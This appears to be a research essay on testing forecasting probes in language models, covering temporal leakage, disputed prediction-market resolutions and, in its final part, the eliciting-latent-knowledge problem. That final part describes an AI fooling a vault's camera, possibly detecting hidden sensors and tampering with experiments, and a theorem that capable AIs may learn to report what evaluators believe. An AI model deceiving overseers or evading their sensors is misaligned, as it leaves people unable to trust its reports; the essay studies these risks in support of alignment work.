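Models forecast worse without recent news, so researchers often add search results to the prompt. In a backtest, they have to restrict the search to pages from before the chosen date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. With Google's filter, 71% of the questions had at least one result containing major information from after the chosen date, and 41% had at least one that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

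The leaks took four forms. A database of missile launches was dated 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. An old article about North Korea had a sidebar linking to news of a later launch. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The fourth form is harder to filter out because the information is in what a page omits. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which reveals that there was none by 2024.

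To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any search results, about the same with clean pages (0.242), and 0.108 with pages that gave or strongly hinted at the answer. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect on a typical set of questions would be smaller.

Even a page that was really written before the date can leak information through its search ranking. In one search in *Pitfalls*, "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. *Pitfalls* suggests ranking pages by simple word counts or with an older model, although this makes the results somewhat worse.

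Filtering search results reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in 1.37% of 10,000 results that had passed its filter. If each prompt contained 50 such results and the leaks were spread evenly, about half of the prompts would include at least one leak. It is safer to save copies of the pages before the questions resolve and search only those copies.

### Questions that give away their answers

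Knowing that a question has already been resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 is given a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". Similarly, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" is in a set of questions that resolved by January 2024, the answer must be "yes". *Pitfalls* found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% in another by Tao and colleagues. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

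Questions generated from news can also reveal the answer by being too specific. One question in Dai, Teehan and Ren's set asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit. To measure this effect, *Pitfalls* trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer from the question alone. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-option questions from that set, against 25% for guessing. On balanced sets of yes-or-no questions, it scored 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, against 50% for guessing. A candidate feature that only tracked a question's style could therefore win a test built from news articles, and might gain a small advantage on questions that people wrote.

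One resolved question can also reveal the answer to another. Training a model on the winner of an election, for example, also reveals who won the primary before it. Training on questions in date order prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on what happened just before each event, so it only learns to forecast a short way ahead. Frozen candidates largely avoid the problem because calibration adjusts only two numbers per candidate, too few to store individual outcomes. A probe with thousands of weights could store many, so anyone who trains one on outcomes should keep related questions out of the test.

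### What leakage does to the comparison

Once an outcome is widely known, the model-belief feature and the human-belief feature should both get it right. The question then no longer separates them, but it doesn't favour either one. Outcomes that reached the training text without becoming common knowledge are a bigger problem because they can favour one feature over the other.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 past questions. The outcomes of 800 made headlines, so the model-belief and human-belief features agree on all of them. Another 100 outcomes appear only in obscure documents. The model-belief feature draws on these documents and gets 90 right, while the human-belief feature represents what people expected and gets 60 right. If their errors are unrelated, the features disagree on 42 of these questions, and the model-belief feature is right on 36 of them. The last 100 outcomes appear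 in no training text, and the features disagree on five. The researcher now has 47 disagreements, as many as the paired test needs, but 42 of them test the model's memory of the outcomes. Keeping only the questions on which the features disagree has raised the share with obscurely leaked outcomes from 10% to 89%.

The test would still have picked the model-belief feature, but it would just as readily have picked a feature that represents whether some document states the claim. The second feature would be useless for questions that no document answers.

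Small leaks have surprisingly large effects. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that a leak moves a forecast some fraction w of the way toward the outcome. If the Brier score without the leak is b, it improves by

b × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would have given an event a 30% chance without a leak, and the event happened. Its Brier score would have been 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, lowers the score to 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome. If the human-belief feature also gives 30%, the leak makes two candidates that would have agreed disagree, and the other candidate gets the better score.

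The gain is largest when b is large, meaning the outcome would have been a surprise. These are also the questions on which a well-informed model could beat human opinion, so a test that selects them is especially vulnerable to leaks.

Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, which included news-style documents about 988 questions. They stated the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model learned less from the documents.

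Training text can leak human forecasts as well as outcomes. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a Manifold market where people had been betting since May 2023, and explaining their bets, on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model was trained on such forecasts, its own forecast won't be independent of them, even if market prices are removed from the prompt.

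### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A simple alternative to removing later knowledge is to instruct the model not to use it. Li and colleagues told nine models to use no information from after 1 January 2023, then compared their performance on questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and questions that resolved after all of them. The two sets seemed similarly hard, since early forecasts by people on Metaculus had similar Brier scores (0.232 and 0.243), so the models should have done about equally well on both if the instruction worked. It removed only 48% of their advantage on the earlier questions. The reduction was 91% on business questions but 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

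The problem hardly ever showed in the models' written reasoning. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning mentioned nothing from after the date, but their Brier scores were 0.097 better on the earlier questions. The other models' scores were 0.067 better on those questions.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions work much better for facts than for their consequences. Models told to go back to an earlier date changed their answers correctly on 82.5% of direct factual questions, but on only 19.2% of questions where they had to ignore an event that affected the answer. For example, a model told to go back to 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, ignoring the pandemic that delayed them. Reasoning models did better here, unlike in Li and colleagues' study. Different measures may explain the difference, because a model can switch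 to the expected answer on a two-option question while its probabilities are still pulled toward what happened.

Neither study used probes, but instructions are probably even less reliable with probes. A probe reads the model's activations, which may still contain the outcome even when the model leaves it out of its answer.

### How to detect a leak

The most common check compares scores before and after the training cutoff. Benhenda had models trade five large technology stocks during six months of 2021, which their training text covered, and six months of 2024, which was supposed to be new to them. The table shows how many percentage points each return was above or below the return from holding the stocks.

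| Trader | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, a commercial model limited to text before 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Rule: buy the stocks that recently did worst | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |

The three ordinary models lost most of their advantage, as they would if they had memorized prices. But the simple rule, which can't memorize anything, also dropped, by 10.8 points. Five stocks and two periods are too few to tell how much of the models' decline came from memorization.

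Zhang and Stadie found a deeper problem with this check. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie proved that researchers can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

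They suggest looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff instead, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at a particular date. They compared GPT-5.5's scores with archived forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests a leak. A comparison of four leading models with two other models found no significant jump at any of their cutoffs, but could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11.

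To choose between candidate truth features, we would check whether one candidate's lead over the other changes abruptly at the cutoff. Leaks that help both candidates equally would not affect that lead. Detecting a drop from being right in 70% of their disagreements to being right in 50% would take about 93 disagreements on each side of the cutoff. If the candidates disagree on 5% of questions, that means about 1,900 questions per side.

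A recall test can detect leakage with fewer resources. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price rose, fell or was unknown. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the price soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. The probability that it would answer "up" or "down" dropped almost to zero for dates after its training data ended. For earlier dates, its forecasts from news headlines predicted returns better when it was more likely to answer "up" or "down" on the recall test. Removing dates from prompts isn't enough to prevent this, since *MemTrial* (2026) found that models kept an advantage before their cutoffs even when the dates were hidden.

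Lee and colleagues suggest using past events that models recall poorly. A recall test could identify these events, but even when a model answers "unknown", its training data may have included enough information to shift its forecast partway toward the actual outcome.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later knowledge. They ask the model to forecast an interest rate twice from the same economic statistics, once with the real date and once with a date far in the future. The forecasts should match if the model uses only the statistics and knowledge from before the cutoff in the prompt. No model they tested passed, and they warn that a model could pass and still be biased.

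Researchers can also test the candidates on outcomes that should be almost impossible to predict, such as whether a share price rose on a given day. Guessing on 400 balanced questions would average 50% accuracy, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a score above 55% probably means that some of the answers leaked. This check would miss leaks confined to elections and other big news.

### Keeping the outcomes out

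None of these tests can prove that a backtest is free of leakage. The surest remedy is still to ask about events that haven't happened yet, though this means waiting for the outcomes. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic indicators by collecting forecasts before each official release. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses questions that close at least 19 months after the models' stated cutoffs.

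Freezing the weights prevents outcomes from leaking into the model through later training, and registering the answers proves that nobody changed them afterward. Neither step shows that the outcome was unknown on the freeze date. A trial result may already be on a conference poster, where a model with a search tool can find it. Researchers therefore need to save the search results on the freeze date and check whether any outcome was already public.

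A test with no leaks can still pick the wrong candidate. *Pitfalls* describes a forecaster who treats one possible election result as certain and bases every other forecast on it. In the paper's simplified version, a hidden coin toss sets the chance of every event in a series at either two thirds or one third. A calibrated forecaster gives every event 50% and has an expected average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who always says two thirds has an expected score of −0.64 if that is the true chance and −0.87 if it isn't. In a long series, either this forecaster or one who always says one third will almost certainly beat the calibrated forecaster. A candidate truth feature could win by the same kind of luck, so researchers should repeat the test from freeze dates on either side of major events.

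The paper also warns that test questions can be skewed toward one subject and that scores can be imperfect. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions it counted came from a single database of armed conflicts. If some outcomes are recorded wrongly, forecasters no longer get the best expected log score by reporting exactly what they believe. When true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 2% of outcomes are wrong, a forecaster does best by keeping forecasts between 3.8% and 96.2%. Limits of 1% and 99%, which are enough for rare surprises, would then be too loose.

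### Models that stop at a chosen date

If a model is trained only on text from before a certain date, its training data can't include later events. Researchers can then use all later history to score its forecasts, even those many years ahead, without waiting. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another on 54 billion tokens of older text.

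Later knowledge can still leak into these models. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts later facts, so Talkie's developers used older software. Fine-tuning on modern conversations would also introduce later knowledge. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues restricted the example answers to vocabulary from historical documents. Outcomes can also leak into the test, because researchers know what happened and may choose questions about people and places that later became important. They could avoid this by taking questions from newspapers of the time.

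A bigger limitation is that these models are weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model this weak is unlikely to predict much that informed people of its time did not. Models with more recent cutoffs can be trained on far more text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 4 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text, come close to the ordinary model Gemma-3-4B in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. These models are still far weaker than the best models of 2026.

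For now, date-limited models are best suited to trying out the method. Researchers could find candidate probes in one of these models, measure how often they disagree, and see whether the probe that best predicts the first few years of outcomes also best predicts later ones. That probe wouldn't transfer to a modern model, but the result would show whether the procedure tends to pick probes that forecast well. A cutoff around 2015 might be a reasonable compromise, since it would provide plenty of web text for training and leave more than ten years of outcomes for the test.

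## Who decides how a question turned out?

Even if no outcome has leaked, researchers still score the candidates against somebody's record of what happened. That record is usually right, but when it's wrong, a candidate that correctly predicted the event scores worse than one that matched the incorrect record.

### How a question gets its answer

A forecasting question normally comes with written criteria that state what counts as "yes", by what date and according to which source. Platforms differ in who applies these criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, but for a few important questions the site names a person or group in advance, called a Resolution Council, to decide. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has an internal team and an Outcome Review Committee for ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction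 Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

Polymarket lets anyone propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. The first objection leads to a new proposal. After a second objection, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty, so each has a reason to predict how the others will vote.

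Metaculus doesn't score questions that can't be resolved fairly. It calls a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. It may also annul a question that had no clear way of resolving "no", since otherwise such questions would count only when they resolved "yes".

The record also comes later than the event. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dates events on Polymarket by the first web report that satisfies a question's rules, because the delay before a question resolves depends on the resolution procedure. A question still open on the freeze date may therefore already have a known answer.

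### Three disputed outcomes

In 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see the outfit but people disagreed about whether it was a suit. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved "yes" and changed to "no" after nine days of disputes, with $242 million traded. UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

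In March of that year, a $7 million market resolved "yes" on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump by the end of the month, although nobody had confirmed a deal (CryptoSlate, *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*). A single wallet had cast about 25% of the votes (*Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*). Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" and gave no refunds.

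The third dispute was over a Kalshi market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. Airstrikes killed him on 28 February. *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market After Invoking 'Death Carveout'* (2026) explains that under Kalshi's rules, if he died, the contract would settle at the last price before his death instead of paying out in full. Traders sued for $54 million, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* (2026), which cites Reuters. A candidate that gave a high probability to Khamenei leaving office would have been right, but there was no "yes" on record to score it against.

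The form of a question can make it impossible to record the outcome correctly. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which had two winners, but Polymarket's system could record only one.

### The adjudicator feature

A model could contain an adjudicator feature, which represents what the resolver will record. On most questions it would match a feature that tracks the event, but the two would differ where the resolver is biased, careless or bound by an odd rule. Suppose the event-tracking feature had given the minerals deal a 5% chance, while the adjudicator feature had given a recorded "yes" a 20% chance because one large holder could swing the vote. The recorded "yes" would have multiplied the odds in favour of the adjudicator feature by four, although no deal existed.

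Models have a reason to learn such a feature, because their training text includes many resolved questions and arguments about them. They also seem able to. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five language models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before the UMA vote. The best one matched the vote on 89.6% of them. The paper presents this as a step toward impartial arbitration, but agreement with the vote measures how well a model predicts the verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. (The figure may also be too high, since a model with web search can come across the result.)

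An adjudicator feature can win even if it has no idea which records will be wrong. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening and the resolver makes a random mistake 5% of the time. The record will then say "yes" with probability

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1%

A feature that gives a probability of 94.1% outscores one that gives the true probability of 99% by an average of 0.057 nats per question. After about 81 such questions, the odds against the more accurate feature would reach 99 to 1.

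Researchers could look for an adjudicator feature, one that tracks how the resolver will rule, without waiting for outcomes. They would keep the statement the same and change only the background text, naming a court as the resolver in one version and a vote of token holders in the other. The probability from a feature that tracks the event itself should stay about the same, while the probability from an adjudicator feature could change. The test would miss an adjudicator feature that represents the habits of resolvers in general, since it wouldn't respond to which resolver is named.

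### How often is the record wrong?

Wen, Zhou and Huang found only 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4%. But undisputed answers stand by default, so we can't tell from this rate how many of them are wrong. Disputed answers are also hard to trust. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in The Defiant (2026), at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome in about one in five disputes.

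Better estimates come from people who checked the answers of automated resolvers. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent to resolve 1,499 questions. The copies disagreed on 131 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found that the system had answered two incorrectly and had answered two more that it should have annulled.

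| Resolver | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus administrators | Questions annulled | About 8% |
| Bosse and colleagues' expert | Questions that should be annulled | 3.9% |
| Bosse and colleagues' agents | Wrong resolutions, including missed annulments | 4.9% |
| Paleka and colleagues' search-based model | Wrong answers to questions based on news | Under 5% |
| Kota's three models, voting | Answers that differ from Kalshi's | 16.6% |

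The 4.9% error rate is uncertain because it is based on only four errors, and its 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Kota's higher rate is partly due to weaker models and a fixed set of at most ten search results per question. That rate also assumes Kalshi's resolutions are correct, so it would count a model as wrong for correctly disagreeing with Kalshi.

Automated resolvers make some mistakes in a consistent direction. The Gemini agents never annulled a question, and they were poor at establishing whether obscure events had happened. They got one question wrong, about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because they took a lack of news to mean that it hadn't happened. Mistakes like this favor any candidate feature that predicts no change.

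### Errors that take sides

Wrongly recorded outcomes affect the test in the same way as misleading early signs. Random errors only increase the number of disagreements it needs. If candidate A is right on 70% of its disagreements with B and the resolver gets 10% of those outcomes wrong at random, A will appear to be right on 66%, and the paired test will need 75 disagreements instead of 47. The table compares this with errors that all go against A.

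| Outcomes recorded wrongly | A appears right, random errors | Disagreements needed | A appears right, errors all against A | Disagreements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 47 | 70% | 47 |
| 5% | 68% | 59 | 65% | 85 |
| 10% | 66% | 75 | 60% | 194 |
| 20% | 62% | 134 | 50% | No number is enough |

If A tracks what the model believes, B tracks what humans believe, and the resolver tends to record what people expected, the resolver's errors would count against A. Collecting more questions doesn't correct this. When the error rate is above 20%, more questions make researchers more confident in the wrong candidate.

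An error rate that looks negligible overall can have this effect. Suppose the two features disagree on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model-belief feature is right on 35 of the 50. If the resolver wrongly sides with popular opinion on ten of those 35, the features tie at 25 each, even though the resolver has recorded 99% of the 1,000 outcomes correctly. Researchers therefore need to measure the error rate on the disagreements rather than on all questions.

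Using a language model as the resolver can introduce the opposite bias. A resolver that shares training text with the model under test may make the same mistakes, and the model-belief feature would then get credit for those errors. Kota found that when DeepSeek-V3 resolved a question wrongly, Llama-3.3-70B also resolved it wrongly 77% of the time.

### When the experts' answer is wrong

Questions with a technical answer have the same problem, because an expert has to work out or interpret the result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, who supplied the solutions. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each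 time.

These were calculations, but experts can also misread experiments. If they did, the answer key would favour the human-belief feature, as human labels do.

Other physics benchmarks had many more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The grading had rejected a model's answer on 98 of them. The paper attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to errors by the grader and eight to errors by the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. In a separate set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, 30 were faulty.

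Part of that rise is automatic, since removing questions that a model failed always raises its score. An error in the key that matches the model's answer is much less likely to be noticed. Researchers would inflate their favourite candidate's score in the same way if they rechecked only the outcomes that went against it. They should recheck every disagreement, or a random sample, and whoever does the rechecking shouldn't know which candidate each outcome favours.

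### Getting better records

Numerical criteria remove much of the room for interpretation. Polymarket settles some markets on cryptocurrency prices automatically by comparing two average prices, so nobody has to vote on the outcome. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas because a formula can be written in many equivalent ways, and a language model judging whether two formulas match could make mistakes. Even so, they discovered after the final runs that two prompts had not specified a convention, and they had to accept more than one answer. A numerical answer key can also contain the wrong number.

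Naming the source in the question can also prevent disputes about the outcome. Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a source will report from questions about the truth, where the source is only an acceptable approximation. "Will the health agency report more than 10,000 deaths?" is the first kind, so the agency's report settles it by definition. But this is a weaker test of whether a candidate tracks the truth, because the candidate gets credit for predicting the report even if the report is wrong. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how far we can trust the instruments and methods behind the report.

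Careful wording can't prevent every dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang gave models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Disputes seem to depend more on how events unfold than on how clear the rules are.

Several resolvers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Kota's three models were each right about 82% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because confident wrong answers led other models to change correct ones. Still, when all three agreed and were confident, which covered 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 71% on the rest.

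When the choice is between two candidates, people can judge every outcome. If two people both judge the same 75 disagreements, at 13 minutes per disagreement, they would need about 33 hours in total. They should apply the written criteria without seeing each other's answers or the candidates' forecasts, and a third person can settle the cases where the first two disagree.

Dropping every disputed question can bias the result. People are more likely to dispute an outcome that surprised them, and those are the outcomes on which the model-belief feature beats the human-belief feature. Suppose the model-belief feature wins 35 of 50 disagreements, and people dispute a fifth of those 35 outcomes and none of the other 15. Dropping the disputed ones leaves a score of 28 to 15. The winning share falls from 70% to 65%, and the number of disagreements needed to detect the lead rises from 47 to 84. It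 is safer to calculate the result with the disputed questions as recorded, without them, and with all of them counted against the leader. If the same candidate leads each time, the choice between candidates doesn't depend on how the disputes are settled.

Researchers can also include the resolver's error rate in the scoring. If a candidate gives an event probability p and the resolver's error rate is e, the candidate's probability for a recorded "yes" becomes p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Applying this to every candidate removes the advantage of a feature that scores better only because it allows for the resolver's random mistakes. It also limits the damage from a single bad record. With e = 5%, a recorded "yes" favors a forecast of 50% over one of 0.1% by a factor of about 10 instead of 500.

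A single error rate is not enough to correct the score if the errors favor one feature. In the 25–25 tie, ten of the human-belief feature's 25 wins were mistakes, and none of the model-belief feature's were. A careful recheck of both groups would find error rates of 40% and 0%, and correcting for them would restore the true score of 35 to 15 in favor of the model-belief feature. This works only if the people rechecking can find out what really happened. If they share the original resolver's misconception, they will confirm the same wrong answers.

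## Does agreement with later observations show truth, or only good prediction of the observations?

Recording outcomes with instruments removes human opinion from the record, but instruments also make mistakes. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high for people with dark skin. A model trained on text about this error could predict both a patient's real oxygen level and the higher reading on the display. It may contain a predicted-observation feature, which represents what instruments will show, as well as a model-belief feature. An outcome test would score both features against the display, not the patient's real oxygen level.

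### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might put a false picture in front of the camera, so that the footage looks perfect while a thief leaves with the diamond.

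To predict that footage, the predictor presumably must track the thief and the false picture. Developers could therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters this training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the actions and the predicted footage alone.

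The two reporters, the translator and the simulator, give the same answers whenever people can judge correctly. Because people supply the training answers, training does not favour the translator, and a single human mistake would favour the simulator, which reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues say that labels from another source would help if they were right where people are fooled. Later outcomes may provide such labels, but not if they record only what the camera shows, because they then favour a feature that predicts the camera image.

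### A thousand readings, ten of them wrong

Suppose researchers ask on each of 1,000 nights whether the diamond is in the vault, and use a camera to determine the answer. On ten nights, the camera shows the diamond even though it is gone. The model predicts all ten errors, and is also always right about whether the diamond is there.

| Feature | Answers that match the camera | Answers that match the diamond |
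|---|---|---|
| Predicted observation | 1,000 | 990 |
| Model belief | 990 | 1,000 |

The researchers see only the scores against the camera, so they pick the wrong feature, and the evidence for it looks overwhelming. The features disagree on ten nights, and the predicted-observation feature matches the camera on all ten. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2/1,024, or 0.2%. If both features give their answers a probability of 99%, the odds against the model-belief feature are about 10²⁰ to one. Researchers might build a 1% rate of random errors into the scoring, as they would for a careless resolver, but this only lowers the odds to about 10¹⁷ to one, because the camera's errors aren't random.

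Suppose the predicted-observation feature gives r, the model's probability that the camera will show a diamond, and the model-belief feature gives t, its probability that the diamond is there. If both are scored on the camera's readings and r is calibrated, the predicted-observation feature's expected lead in log score each night is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between r and t, which is never negative. The test therefore cannot favour the model-belief feature on average, and running it for more nights increases the expected total lead whenever r and t differ.

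The model-belief feature can at best tie with the predicted-observation feature, which happens if the camera fails at random. Both features then say "absent" on the ten bad nights, while the camera shows a diamond, and both score 990. If the model can even partly predict the failures, the predicted-observation feature does better. Suppose the diamond is missing on 33 nights, and the model correctly estimates a 30% chance that the camera will show it anyway. Both features answer "absent" every time, so they get the same number right. But if the predicted-observation feature gives "present" a probability of 30% and the model-belief feature gives it 1%, the predicted-observation feature's total log score is higher by 26 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 billion to one.

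Occasional checks don't solve the problem if researchers mix them in with the readings. If they open the vault on a random tenth of the 1,000 nights and record what is really there, they will catch one of the ten errors on average, and the scores become 999 and 991. The model-belief feature scores higher only if the checks cover more than half of the errors. Researchers need far fewer checks if they open the vault only on nights when the features disagree. If the model-belief feature is right on the first six of those nights, the result is significant at the 5% level.

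### A sensor the model doesn't know about

Opening the vault is a second measurement, and a capable AI system might interfere with that one too. John Maxwell, one of the winners of a contest to solve the vault problem (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*), suggested keeping the second measurement secret. Developers would install another sensor on a closed circuit and leave it out of the data from which the AI learns about the vault. An AI that had learned to fool the first sensor would have no reason to fool the hidden one, so the hidden sensor would show whether the diamond was really safe. Maxwell acknowledged that the AI might find out about the hidden sensor, especially if developers kept checking it while they improved the system.

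Christiano looked for situations in which this and similar ideas would fail. He claimed only that these failures are possible, not likely, because he wanted a method that works even in the worst case.

The human simulator might predict the hidden sensor as well. It could forecast the readings of every sensor in the building and then report what a person would conclude from all of them. Christiano thought this might take little more computation than predicting one sensor. The AI might notice the new sensor or infer its position from the developers' past behaviour. If it was unsure, it could predict what such a sensor would show.

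Maxwell replied that developers control the training data. If all of it dates from before the sensor existed and contains nothing about where developers tend to put sensors, the AI is unlikely to have learned to account for that sensor. Maxwell also sketched a more elaborate defence, calling it half-baked. Developers would train a reporter on cases where the second sensor's readings decide the answer, then use it with a fixed recording in which that sensor shows nothing unusual. An AI would gain nothing by fooling the second sensor, because the reporter would never receive its real readings.

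A related proposal was to train the AI to predict what a sensor would show at any position and angle, even where none was installed. Christiano doubted that the predictions would make sense for sensors that don't exist, because the AI might treat a description of such a sensor as a sign that someone had altered the data. Maxwell suggested splicing recordings together to teach the AI the intended behaviour. Christiano answered that the AI might then learn to predict the process that produced the spliced recordings, which brings back the original problem.

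Researchers could also run an experiment after the fact, such as X-raying the room. Christiano worried that every experiment might miss the fault. In an extreme example, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room and can imitate the result of any test. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk. More realistically, the AI could have tampered with the instruments that record the experiment.

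An experiment proposed by an AI might also create the evidence it reports. If a sequence of actions can make any room look tampered with, a suspicious result isn't evidence of earlier tampering. Developers might look for short sequences, on the theory that exposing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. But suppose it takes N steps to undo tampering that took 10N + 100 steps. Ten steps would expose tampering that took 200, but exposing tampering that took 1,100 would take 100 steps, about as many as tampering from scratch. Developers could then be unable to tell the most heavily tampered room from an untouched one. Maxwell's replies didn't address these two worries about experiments.

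Both of those worries mainly apply to a system that acts on the world. A frozen language model that answers questions about a drug trial cannot alter the trial unless someone acts on its answers. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the model predicts the readings of several instruments at once. Models are trained on text about the weaknesses of laboratory methods, so one feature could easily represent what the usual set of tests will show.

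### A theorem about training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument about the vault into theorems. In its setting, an AI answers questions and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is honest if the AI considers it the most probable one. An AI is robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its objective however the probabilities in its environment change. An evaluation simulator says whatever the evaluator believes, so the human simulator is one example.

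If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. This matches the case of the ten foreseen camera errors. If the mistakes are noise, honest answers may still earn the most reward, as in the tie. Friedl and colleagues prove that even with perfect evaluation during training, the training method may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the method has no preference among AIs that perform equally well in training.

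These results assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that the AI can't be wrong about what it observes. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the AI makes one kind of decision with one objective, that no single policy is best under all probabilities, and that the AI's answers don't affect the facts in question. Even then, it holds only for almost all environments. The theorem about perfect evaluation shows that training may go wrong but gives no estimate of how often.

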